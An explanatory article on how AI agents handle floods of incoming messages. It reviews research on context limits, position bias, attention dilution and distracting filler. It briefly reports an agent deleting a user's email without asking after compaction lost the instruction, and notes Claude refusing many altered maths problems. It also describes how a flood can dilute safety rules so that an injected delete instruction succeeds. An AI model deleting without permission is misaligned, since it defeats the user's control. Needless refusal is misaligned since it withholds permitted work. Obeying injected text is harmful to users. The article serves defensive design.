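# Attention as a scarce resource: how AI agents should triage a flood of incoming messages

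## What an agent reads, and why a flood of messages can harm it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads some text, chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as an email account or a command shell, and then reads the result. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, gives nearly the same definition. Many agents now read inboxes and other channels that strangers can write to. But an agent can read only a limited amount of text, and it often reads less reliably as the amount grows. A flood is more incoming material than the receiver can handle well, whether or not anyone intends harm. Triage means deciding which items to handle now, later, in shortened form or not at all.

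### The window and what fills it

Language models read text as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A model's context window is the most it can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens the window to a "working memory", separate from the far larger body of text used in training, and counts the model's own response as part of it. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles the input, runs the tools and enforces limits on steps, time and money. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so if it needs a fact or a rule at step fifty, the harness has to include it in the input for that step.

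A working agent's context window begins with a system message, in which the developer sets out the agent's general duties, and descriptions of the tools. The user's instructions, the results of each tool call, the agent's earlier replies and any notes it has made for itself come after these. Incoming messages usually arrive as tool results, so when the agent opens the inbox, the text of the emails is added to the window. Labels mark the source of each part, but the model processes all of it as one long sequence.

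Suppose an agent with a 200,000-token context window manages someone's email. The user has told it to tidy the inbox and to ask before deleting anything. Asking before deleting is a standing instruction, a rule that applies for the whole session. The inbox has 400 unread messages of 1,500 tokens each, or 600,000 tokens in total. The window could fit only 133 of them, even if it held nothing else.

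Some models have larger context windows. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 200,000 tokens for the company's small Haiku 4.5 model and a million for three bigger models. A million-token window would hold all 400 messages and would not overflow until the 667th.

### How a flood does harm

A flood of messages can harm an agent even when it all fits in the context window. Most of the messages are filler, text that the task does not need. As filler piles up around a fact or an instruction, it can weaken the influence of that fact or instruction, an effect called dilution. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from the retrieval software company Chroma, tested 18 models on simple tasks, such as finding one sentence in a long document or copying out a run of repeated words. Performance fell as the input grew longer, even though the tasks stayed equally hard. Some filler does more damage because it draws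 the model away, either by resembling the relevant material or by posing a task of its own. Such filler is called a distractor. *Context Rot* tested the effect of distractors by scattering sentences that almost answered the question through the document. Adding one lowered performance, and adding four lowered it further.

Those models are more than a year old, and finding a sentence is a different task from obeying a rule, so we can't use Chroma's results to estimate how often the inbox agent would delete without asking. But the results do make it unsafe to assume that a model will read everything in its context window equally well. Anthropic describes the decline as gradual, with models still highly capable on long inputs but less precise.

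If the messages do not fit in the window, as in the example, some text has to be removed. The crudest method is to drop the oldest text, and Anthropic's *Context windows* mentions such a "first in, first out" arrangement for chat interfaces. The user gave the rule about deleting at the start of the session, so it would be among the first things dropped. A harness that resends the system message with every call protects the rules in that message, but not a rule that the user typed into the conversation.

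The other common method is compaction, which replaces older context with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* describes how this works in a chat. If the next turn might overfill the window, the application holds it back while the model summarises the conversation so far. The summary then replaces the history, and the application passes on the held turn. Anthropic's guide warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only shows later. An instruction to "ask before deleting" is one such detail. It doesn't apply while the agent is only sorting mail, and little in the recent history marks it as important, so the summary may have dropped it by the time of the first deletion. One user gave this explanation for an agent's deletion of their email in 2026.

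A flood can also exhaust the agent's time or money without causing a single error of reading. At the input price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, $8 per million tokens, one pass over the 600,000 tokens costs $4.80. But an agent that works in a loop rarely makes only one pass, because the harness sends the whole window again at every step. If the agent opens messages of *m* tokens one at a time and keeps them all, then after *n* messages the model has processed

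*m* + 2*m* + … + *nm* = *m* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

With *m* = 1,500 and *n* = 133, the agent processes about 13.4 million tokens in filling its 200,000-token window once. At full price, that costs about $107. Caching, in which the provider stores its processing of text that the model has already read, cuts the price of rereading to $0.20 per million tokens, or about $2.60 in total. Opening the messages in batches also helps. A well-designed harness can therefore keep the bill small. Otherwise, the bill grows with the square of the number of messages, even though sending them costs the sender almost nothing.

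The time spent reading is harder to dismiss. At ten seconds a message, an agent needs over an hour to read all 400, and the one urgent email may be last. If the harness caps the number of steps, the agent may stop before reaching it.

### Accidents, attacks and prompt injection

The 400 messages might have piled up over a two-week holiday, or someone might have sent them to swamp the agent. The load on the context window is the same either way, but a deliberate sender can choose the length and timing of the messages, make them look like real work, and send more if the first batch has no effect. A triage method that works well on ordinary mail may therefore do much worse against an attacker.

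Flooding differs from prompt injection, in which the model mistakes text in an input for an instruction from its user or operator. All 400 messages could be polite and true, and a filter that checked each one for hidden commands would rightly pass them all, leaving the agent just as swamped. But a flood can also make prompt injection more effective. If the messages dilute the rule about deleting, or push it out of the context window, the agent is more likely to follow a single injected instruction to delete.

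### Simon's argument

The idea that plentiful information has a downside is much older than language models. Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for research on how organisations make decisions, described it in a 1971 talk, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". People often credit the talk with the term "attention economy", but Steven Johnson, who went back to the original lecture for Adjacent Possible's *Condensing The Iceberg*, points out that Simon never used the phrase.

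Simon compared information to rabbits in a passage that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints. His neighbours had bought their daughter a pair, which turned out to be male and female, and the neighbourhood soon had many rabbits. Rabbits eat lettuce, so lettuce becomes scarce as they multiply. Information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it. In his best-known line, Simon concluded that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", which means that people must allocate their attention among more sources than they can follow.

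It also follows, Simon argued, that recipients bear most of the cost of information. He suggested that his friends calculate what the *New York Times* cost them by adding the value of their reading time to its price. The total alarmed them, but they kept their subscriptions. Email and an agent's inbox divide the work in the same way, with the sender writing each message and the recipient having to read it.

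Simon drew a design rule from this, and *Information and Attention* quotes it at length. A new computer or department in an organisation reduces the load on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. It can do so by receiving and storing material that others would otherwise have to receive, or by turning its input into something that takes less time to read. Simon thought designers should start from how much information a system lets them withhold, rather than from what it will supply, as they usually do.

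His example of this mistake was a Foreign Office whose teletype machines fell behind on incoming dispatches whenever world events picked up (reprinted in Caulfield, 2018, *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*). The officials replaced the teletypes with much faster line printers, and apparently nobody asked whether the people receiving the dispatches, including the Foreign Minister, could handle the extra volume. A bigger context window can be a similar mistake, because it gives the model more text without ensuring that the model uses it well.

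The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same panel, thought Simon was too keen to throw information away. In Caulfield's account, Deutsch saw attention as a chain of operations in which a person notices an object, keeps track of it, interprets it, chooses a response, carries it out and learns from the result. Most of these steps draw on memory. Deutsch also wanted some redundancy, so that no single bottleneck could eliminate a relevant item. This is a good reason for an inbox agent not to rely on one filter, since a message that the filter wrongly drops leaves nothing in the context window to prompt a second look.

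### How far the comparison with human attention goes

The word "attention" covers at least three different things here, and Simon's argument, which was about people, fits some of them better than others. In his 1967 paper *Motivational and Emotional Controls*, he argued that a person can attend to only a few items at once, so at least some mental processes have to run one after another. That is why, according to the summary of his 1971 talk in UBS's *Attention economy*, he measured a message's burden by how much of the recipient's time it took, not by how much information it contained.

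Attention in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, is an arithmetical operation. For each token the model scores the other tokens available to it, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It does this for a whole input in parallel. Because the weights have a fixed sum, extra tokens can shrink the share that goes to a relevant one. In a toy case where one token scores 10 points above all the rest, which score equally, its weight among *n* tokens is

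e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + *n* − 1).

That is about 96% when *n* is 1,000 and about 10% when *n* is 200,000. This only partly resembles Simon's scarcity, because raising the token's lead from 10 points to about 15.3 would bring its weight back to 96% at 200,000 tokens. Real models also compute many sets of weights across many layers, and training can sharpen them, so dilution is possible but not inevitable. Anthropic's guide attributes the loss of reliability partly to the number of pairwise relations (*n*² for *n* tokens, or 40 billion in a full 200,000-token window) and partly to training texts that are mostly short. Both explanations are plausible, but the guide reports no experiment that separates them.

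The agent's budget of tokens, money and time comes closest to what Simon had in mind. It is finite, so whatever one message uses is unavailable for the next. However, a person who throws away a letter after one line avoids reading the rest, whereas an email in the agent's context window takes up space and uses tokens at every later step until the harness removes it. Providers also charge by volume, which Simon set aside as a measure of cost. On the other hand, an agent's owner can start ten more copies of it, an option a Foreign Minister doesn't have.

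### The possible responses

An agent, or the harness around it, can rank the messages and read the most important first. Ranking also takes attention, which a reader commenting on The Noisy Channel's *You Can't Hurry Relevance* (2010) called a kind of tax. Checking the sender and subject line takes little attention, but the sender controls the subject line.

An agent can isolate the messages so that they never enter the context window that holds the user's rules. Anthropic's guide describes sub-agents that work in fresh windows and often return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. If ten sub-agents each read 40 emails totalling 60,000 tokens, the main agent would receive 10,000 to 20,000 tokens instead of 600,000. This is also a form of summarising, so the one detail that mattered may be lost.

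An agent can defer a message. Simon's father had a rule, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman", which gave him time to find the flaw in a fast talker's argument. Deferring can fail for social reasons. *You Can't Hurry Relevance* recounts a personal attempt in 2008 to read email once a day, abandoned because colleagues expected quicker answers. An agent can also refuse messages by blocking a sender or capping how many it will accept, but it may shut out someone with a real need.

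Finally, the agent can escalate to a person, as the rule about deleting requires. But the person's attention is the scarce resource Simon was writing about. An agent that sends its user 400 questions about 400 emails has only passed the flood on to the user, and by Simon's test it speaks more than it listens. One question covering the 300 obvious newsletters would follow the rule and still save the user most of the reading.

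## Experiments on how input length and position affect models

Each of these responses has drawbacks, so it helps to know how badly a model reads a long input without them. People often merge two questions: whether the position of the relevant text matters, and whether the amount of other text matters. If only position mattered, the harness could put the user's rule in a good spot, and 400 emails would do no more harm than 40. If length also does harm independently, the model will perform worse as emails accumulate, even with the rule in the best spot.

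Researchers can separate the effects of input length and position by changing one at a time. They test position by moving the relevant passage within a text of fixed length, and length by adding filler while leaving the passage alone.

### Where the relevant text stands

The best-known position experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because its models date from 2023. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. They gave each model a question along with 10, 20 or 30 passages from Wikipedia, none longer than 100 tokens. Exactly one passage contained the answer. A search system had chosen the others for their apparent relevance, so they were distractors. The researchers then moved the answer passage from slot to slot and counted how often the model's reply contained a correct answer. The 20-passage inputs came to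 about 3,000 tokens and gave these results:

| Slot of the answer passage | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when the passage containing the answer moved from first to tenth. In the worst positions, the model did worse than it did with no passages, when it answered 56.1% of the questions from memory. Its accuracy plotted against position forms a U-shaped curve, and the dip is usually called "lost in the middle".

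Claude-1.3 looks much steadier, with accuracy varying by only about four points between the best and worst positions of the answer passage. But it scored 76.1% when given that passage alone, and adding the other 19 passages lowered its accuracy by 16 points even at the best position, so extra text can greatly reduce a model's accuracy even when position has little effect.

Liu and colleagues tested some obvious explanations for the dip in accuracy in the middle of the input. Models might have learned that search results come sorted with the best first, so the researchers shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random, but the accuracy curve was still U-shaped. It also kept that shape when they replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, although every model's accuracy rose. A bigger context window didn't help either. The 4,000-token and 16,000-token versions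 of GPT-3.5-Turbo had almost identical curves on inputs that fitted in both.

Studies of longer inputs found different effects of position. *Lost in the Middle* used inputs of a few thousand tokens for its questions, whereas *HELMET* (2024), a collection of long-input tests, went up to 128,000. The models it tested generally did best with text near the end of the input, and on long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start.

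Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suggested that these results differ because the effect of position depends on how much of the model's window the input fills, not on its length in tokens. They tested six open models with windows between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, hiding short logic puzzles at the start, middle or end of unrelated text. The whole input filled between 6% and 100% of the window. Accuracy dipped for puzzles in the middle when the input filled up to about half the window. Past that point, accuracy held up at the end but fell at the start to the level of the middle or below it. In a full window, the models did best on puzzles at the end, then the middle, then the start.

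If the same thing happened to the inbox agent with a 200,000-token window, the change would come at around 100,000 tokens, or 66 emails. The user's rule about deleting, typed at the start of the session, would go from one of the best positions to the worst. But the experiments tested six open models, none at the frontier even then, on four sets of 100 puzzles. The fraction of the window filled may also be a proxy for another factor. Veseli and colleagues suggest the dip could come from developers training their models more heavily on short texts.

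The same experiment paired every puzzle with a lookup question whose answer appeared word for word in the text. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of puzzles were solved when the model got the lookup right, compared with 35% to 52% when it got the lookup wrong, which is about what guessing would achieve on questions with two possible answers. Position also made much less difference to puzzle results when the lookup succeeded. So position seems mainly to affect whether the model finds the text, and only slightly what it does with the text afterwards.

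*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent study because it covers models from 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.6 trillion. It copied the 20-document design from 2023 and moved the answer among the same five slots, with 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst slot was 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 2.1 points, or about ten questions out of 500, for GPT-5.2. Chance alone would produce some gap even in a model with no position effect, because the measure subtracts the worst slot from the best.

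Most of the curves still show a slight U shape, but a difference of 2.1 points would probably matter little in an inbox. When DeepSeek's models reasoned at length before answering, their accuracy varied even less with position. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which this reasoning had helped one of the models. In about two thirds of them, it helped by reconciling conflicting documents or picking out the most relevant one.

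This result calls for some caution. Li and colleagues drew their other documents at random, which makes them easier to dismiss than the near misses used in 2023, so part of the improvement since GPT-3.5-Turbo may come from an easier test. The gap was also wider in some other languages, reaching 6.2 points in Arabic for DeepSeek-V4. The main limitation is that 20 documents fill only a small part of a modern context window, so the study provides little evidence about what happens at 200,000 tokens, let alone a million.

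Another of its tests, which is closer to triage, used multiple-choice questions with the correct answer placed in each of the four positions in turn. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English but by 20.8 points in Chinese. An agent that picks the most urgent message from a list faces a similar task, and its choice should not depend on the order of the messages.

*General Decision Models* (2026) tested how well three models used a supporting sentence hidden in 4,000 to 16,000 tokens of other material. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, which chooses from a fixed set of decisions instead of writing free text. All three used the sentence least well when it was near the middle. This dip has shrunk in at least one kind of test, but it hasn't disappeared, even in large models released this year.

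### How much other text there is

Chroma tested whether models could find one sentence in a long document, using eight input lengths and eleven positions for the sentence. Position made no notable difference, but length did, especially when the question and the hidden sentence had less in common. Position did matter in Chroma's copying task, where models more often put the one odd word in the right place when it stood near the beginning.

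In a further test, closer to an assistant's real work, models answered 306 questions about a user's past chats. They did this once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Reasoning first improved results with both versions, but a gap remained. Anthropic's Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they tended to reply that they couldn't tell. The test counts that as a failure, but an inbox agent that says it is unsure is much safer than one that guesses.

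Chroma stands to gain if people distrust long inputs, because it sells a database that finds relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. The chat test also doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a model given the full history has the extra task of finding the relevant parts before reasoning about them.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove that weakness. They split problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming into the evidence and the question, put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, and filled the space between them with essays. In a separate run, they asked each model to recite the evidence and the question exactly, and it scored zero for a single wrong character. At 30,000 tokens, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B recited 970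 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy on those problems was still 24.2% lower than without the essays.

The researchers then removed possible causes one by one:

- They replaced the essays with blank space, which carries almost no information. Llama and the other small model, Mistral-7B, did better than with essays, but at 30,000 tokens they still lost at least 7%, and Llama lost 48% on sums of three numbers.
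- They moved the evidence next to the question and put the blank space in front of both. Losses still reached 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.
- They blocked the models from attending to the filler at all, so that the calculation used only the evidence and the question. The filler's one remaining effect was to push the two further apart in the model's numbering of positions. At 30,000 tokens, Llama's scores were still 20 to 50 points lower than with no filler, and Mistral's 8 to 34 points lower.

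The last result is the strangest, because the models used exactly the same words as in the short version. It suggests that large distances between words alone cause these models problems, perhaps because they saw few such distances in training.

It is less clear how much of this applies to bigger models. Du and colleagues ran the blank-space test on three commercial models from 2024 and 2025. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematics problems and nothing on the sums, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. The paper's Claude figures for two different tasks match in every column, which looks like a copying error, so they are best set aside. The commercial models sometimes refused to recite long inputs, so nobody measured whether their recall was perfect. The evidence that length does harm despite perfect recall is therefore good for the two small open models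 but only suggestive for large ones.

This finding is compatible with the one from Veseli and colleagues that reasoning fails when lookup fails. They asked why accuracy varies between positions at a given length, and failed lookups can explain most of that variation even if length also makes reasoning worse at every position.

In the same paper, Mistral recovered most of its performance when it first copied out the relevant evidence and then solved the problem from that copy alone, in a fresh and much shorter input. This raised its mathematics score with 26,250 tokens of essays from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model could still find the evidence in the long input, and could still solve the problem once the other text was gone.

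### How far the problem has shrunk

The best models have nearly solved simple lookup in long inputs. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER, for years the standard long-input test, as largely saturated, meaning that frontier models score too near the top for it to tell them apart. The threshold for calling an input "long" has also risen. The longest inputs GPT-3.5-Turbo received in *Lost in the Middle* were about 15,000 tokens, whereas *You don't need long context* (2026) uses "long" for inputs of roughly 256,000 tokens or more.

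Tasks that require a model to combine many pieces of a long text have improved less. *LEAPS* (2026) compared models' abilities on inputs from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Recall of stated facts stayed fairly steady. State tracking, in which a model follows how something changes through a long chain of updates, kept declining as inputs grew, because one missed update makes the final answer wrong. Learning a pattern from examples improved at first, because longer inputs supplied more examples, and then got worse.

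*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found much the same split with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. The models did quite well on many of the basic tasks, but their scores dropped sharply as the tasks got harder. *Trained Agentic Context Management* likewise notes that frontier models have not saturated OOLONG, in which a model classifies many items in a long document and then answers questions about the totals.

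Handling an inbox requires both lookup and state tracking. An agent does lookup when it finds a flight number in one of 80 emails, and state tracking when it works out which of 40 messages in a thread has the final meeting time. The more recent tests suggest that an agent is far more likely to get state tracking wrong.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, gave a model a collection of short documents and asked it to name the one that best answered a question. Google's Gemini-3-flash was right 95.0% of the time with 500 documents (about 45,000 tokens), but only 16.2% of the time with 10,000 documents (about a million tokens).

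Most of Gemini's drop probably comes from a harder choice between documents rather than from the length of the input. The larger collection contains far more near misses, because the researchers deliberately filled it with documents that resembled the right one. They also ran an ordinary search model on the same collections, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, even though it scores each document against the question separately and so can't be affected by surrounding text. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the 16.2% as the effect of a million tokens alone, but the result still matters for triage, since a flood of plausible messages makes the choice harder in the same way.

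Evidence from working agents points the same way. *EdgeBench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks with context windows of 200,000 and one million tokens. Both versions could also keep notes and files outside the window. The agent with the larger window was 5.8 points ahead after two hours and 4.4 points ahead after twelve, so the benefit of having more of its history in view outweighed any loss of precision from the longer input. However, that history was the agent's own record of the job, and most of it was presumably useful, whereas a flood of messages would fill the same space with text that isn't useful.

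*ProgramDistill* (2026) tested whether long inputs explain why coding agents fail at harder tasks. Nine models had to make chains of dependent repairs, and deeper chains came with longer inputs. The inputs stopped growing much after a depth of four, but scores kept falling. Among runs with inputs of similar size, deeper tasks were still harder. So if an agent fails late in a long session, we can't conclude that the length caused it.

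All of these models have successors, so the scores probably understate what the best agents can do in December 2026. Most of the tests also measure whether a model can find or combine information, not whether it obeys a rule like "ask before deleting". A model might recite that rule perfectly and still fail to apply it, as happened when Llama recited evidence but didn't use it.

### Causal masking and the pull of both ends

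Part of the position effect seems to come from the design of the models. Most language models use causal masking, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The effect of this mask builds up across a model's many layers.

A three-token text can show this. Suppose every token spreads its attention equally over itself and all earlier tokens. In the first layer, the third token takes a third of its content from each of the three. It does the same in the second layer, but half of the second token's content now comes from the first token. Counting such indirect routes, the third token's content after two layers comes 61% from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself. After three layers, the first token's share is 79%.

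Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a model made only of such attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. This holds regardless of what the text means, as long as the attention scores stay within bounds. The researchers acknowledged that real models don't behave this way.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference mainly by residual connections. A layer in a real model adds the result of attention to a token's existing content instead of replacing it, so each token keeps much of its own content. This favours the end of the text, where the model makes its next prediction. If each token in the three-token example keeps half of its content at every layer and takes the other half from attention, the shares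 after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%, and the middle token has the least influence. Common methods of encoding position strengthen the bias towards the end by favouring nearby tokens.

This account fits the measurements well. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared its predictions with the actual influence of tokens in 30 combinations of models and datasets, and the average mismatch was about 85% smaller than under the theory with attention alone. But a token in the middle can have less influence on average and still have enough for the model to answer accurately when the question calls for it.

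### What training adds

Training also affects the shape of the curve. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to look up items in lists of eight. When the right answer was equally likely to be at any position, the networks were biased towards the start, and the bias grew with the number of layers, but the curve was not U-shaped. It became U-shaped when the answers in the training data were at the two ends.

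Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, trained GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on two tasks from research on human memory, using lists of 64 words. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and the other was to recall only the last few words. Models trained on the first task tended to begin their recall at the start of the list, and models trained on the second recalled the end best. Training GPT-2 on both tasks together produced a U-shaped accuracy curve, with better recall of words at the start and end of the list than in the middle. Llama, trained on both, still recalled nearly everything but began from either end of the list.

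Salvatore and colleagues interpret this pattern as an adaptation to ordinary text, which sometimes requires a model to recall something from anywhere in a document but more often requires the last few sentences. In their view, a model with limited capacity develops a compromise between the two. The model's design still matters, because T5, an older model whose encoder reads text in both directions, showed no preference for the start when trained on the whole-list task. Attention sinks, early tokens that attract a large share of attention even though they mean little, also contribute. When the researchers disrupted the sinks, the advantage of the start disappeared and recall of the whole list declined, but recall of the last few words did not.

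The two kinds of explanation are compatible. Causal masking and residual connections bias a model towards the ends of its input, and training determines how much this bias causes errors. That would explain why position gaps can shrink without a new design. Qwen3-1.7B and the 235-billion-parameter model in the same family both use causal masking, but their gaps in the English 20-document test were 6.8 and 2.3 points respectively.

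### Softmax dilution

The effect of length may have a different cause, the dilution that occurs in softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights. In the earlier toy case, one token scored 10 points above all the others. The table extends that case to longer inputs and also shows the lead the token would need to keep half of the attention. For an input of *N* tokens, that lead is the natural logarithm of *N* − 1.

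| Tokens in the input (*N*) | Weight with a lead of 10 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 |

The middle column shows that a model with a fixed lead loses its focus as the input grows. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) gives the general result that if scores can't exceed some limit, every softmax weight must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/*N*. But the right-hand column shows that each tenfold increase in length requires only another 2.3 points of lead, so a model that can raise its scores a little as the input grows can keep its focus.

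One way to do this is to multiply all the scores by the logarithm of the input length, which *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) proposed. If a relevant token leads by Δ and the model multiplies the scores by *s* log *N*, the token's weight becomes roughly

1 / (1 + *N*^(1 − *s*Δ)).

As long as *s*Δ is greater than 1, the weight no longer falls as *N* grows. Sparse attention can also prevent this fall because it sets the weights of low-scoring tokens to exactly zero, so adding more of them changes nothing.

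Gollapudi and colleagues measured dilution in a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, that they built to pick the right document out of a collection. They tracked how much of one important layer's output came from that document. The share fell from 0.91 with 500 documents to 0.01 with 10,000. The output as a whole shrank by only about a third, so almost all of what remained came from the wrong documents. On one set of questions, the model's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 0.5%, while the ordinary search model's fell only from 99.0% to 79.5%. A larger collection makes the choice harder, but that can't be the main cause of the model's drop, because the search model declined far less.

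Two changes aimed at dilution recovered most of the lost accuracy. Scaling the scores with the logarithm of the number of documents raised accuracy on those questions to 56.8%. Letting the later layers attend only to the 256 most promising documents raised it to 78.5%, almost level with the search model. These results are strong evidence that dilution caused the collapse in this model. However, the model had trained on collections of only 256 documents, and 10,000 is about 40 times more. A model trained on long inputs should lose less accuracy.

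The measurements also show that the toy calculation is too pessimistic. On another set of questions, the scaling raised accuracy from almost nothing to within a few points of the search model, even though the right document still received only 1.9% of the attention in the layer measured. A weight of 0.02 is apparently sometimes enough. One of a real model's many attention calculations may pick out the right text when the others miss it. Relevant passages also contain many tokens rather than one, and a model that writes out its reasoning can copy a fact from far back in the input to a position near its answer.

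But dilution can't fully explain the effect of length. When Du and colleagues blocked their models from attending to the filler, performance still fell. Unfamiliar distances probably account for that loss, and rescaling the scores would not reduce it.

How much a model has to sharpen its attention also depends on what the other text contains. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) notes that earlier theories gave amounts ranging from the square root of log *N* to the square of log *N*, and proves that the right amount depends on how many tokens have attention scores close to the highest one. This suggests that a model would find one urgent message harder to pick out among 300 similar emails than among 300 newsletters of the same length.

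## Experiments with distracting and hostile filler

Hayase and Karakida's result suggests that the content of filler matters as well as its amount. Researchers can test this by adding text that is likely to interfere. Such text might do harm through its length, its resemblance to what the model needs, or an instruction to the model. These causes have different remedies. For example, reading mail in small batches reduces length, but it doesn't help with a single short email that looks like the right one.

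### One irrelevant sentence

The best-known early experiment tested models that are long obsolete. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school maths problems that models of the time could solve and added one sentence to each that left the answer unchanged. In a problem about how many fairground tickets Jeanne still needs, the extra sentence might give someone's shoe size or the distance her father rides to the bus station. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, working step by step, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the altered ones.

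A single sentence adds so few tokens that length can't explain the loss. The sentence's resemblance to the problem explains part of it. Accuracy was 80.7% with an off-topic sentence and 63.1% with an on-topic one. Sentences about a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem also lowered accuracy more than sentences about strangers. A common mistake was to use the irrelevant number in the calculation.

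The model answered correctly under every version of the extra sentence for only 6% of the problems. Each problem had about 40 versions, so even a model that got each version right 95% of the time, independently, would pass all 40 for only 13% of problems. The strict measure is still the relevant one for a hostile sender, who can try many versions and may need only one to work.

Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Having it write 20 answers and taking the majority answer raised accuracy to 88.1%.

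Newer models do better but can use many more tokens. *DAGGER* (2026) tested small open models on Bengali maths problems with distractors. The models that reason at length before answering were the most accurate, but their accuracy still fell by 14 to 20 percentage points, and they used about 3,100 tokens per problem, compared with about 600 for standard models. Much as in 2023, the most damaging distractors gave quantities that belonged to a related person or thing.

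The evidence on frontier models is less direct. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition maths problems in 13 ways and tested eight models on them. The frontier models mostly handled the changes, although Claude refused many of the altered problems. Open-weight models had average accuracy losses of up to 54%. Because the changes garbled or rearranged the text instead of adding plausible distractors, the results suggest but don't show that the best models can now ignore a stray sentence.

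The same benchmark also had models solve several unrelated problems one after another in a single context window. Open models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters did worse on the later problems, even though no filler had been added. The models' own earlier work had the same effect as filler, and an agent that sorts 400 emails in one session accumulates a lot of earlier work.

### Filler that resembles the task

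In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 11 sets of tasks, first with no added text, then with a random document, a random chat history, or a look-alike that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table gives some scores for Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, in percent.

| Task | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Look-alike |
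|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that draw on several documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Competition maths | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Customer service, retail | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Customer service, airline | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 |

Look-alikes severely hurt performance on questions about documents but were no worse than random text for competition maths. One plausible reason is that a maths problem contains everything the model needs, whereas a false document on the right subject competes with the true ones. Random chats barely affected the document questions but nearly halved the retail score, perhaps because an old conversation has the same form as a customer-service agent's real work. Whether text counts as irrelevant therefore depends on the task, and for an inbox agent every unwanted email has the same form as the emails it needs to handle.

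The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, is for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Lee and colleagues averaged its scores with the harmonic mean, which one score near zero can drag down, and the model's retail score had fallen from 10.2% to 0.8%. An ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls by 45%. For Gemini-2.5-Pro with look-alikes, the ordinary average falls by 29%, compared with the published 38%.

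Lee and colleagues also argue that random text alone can undo a model's alignment, but the drops in score they cite came from look-alikes. On a test of social bias, for instance, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score fell from 94.0% to 60.5% with a look-alike, but only to 90.0% with a random document.

Their result on agents is more worrying for triage, because an inbox agent receives all its mail as tool results. Tools such as a search engine and a calculator improved the models' scores when nothing was added, but when any of the three distractors was present, models with tools did worse than the same models without them. The researchers think that agents trust tool results too readily, and that a wrong partial conclusion then feeds into later steps.

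Prompting hardly helped. With look-alikes in the input, a small Qwen model averaged 24.6, and a prompt meant to make it resist them raised the average to 25.0. Training that rewarded correct answers raised it to 31.5, and adding a reward for identifying the helpful material raised it to 33.4. Gemini-2.5-Pro was a leading model in 2025 but isn't one now, so the differences between kinds of filler are more useful than the scores themselves and may well hold for longer.

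### Extra tasks in the input

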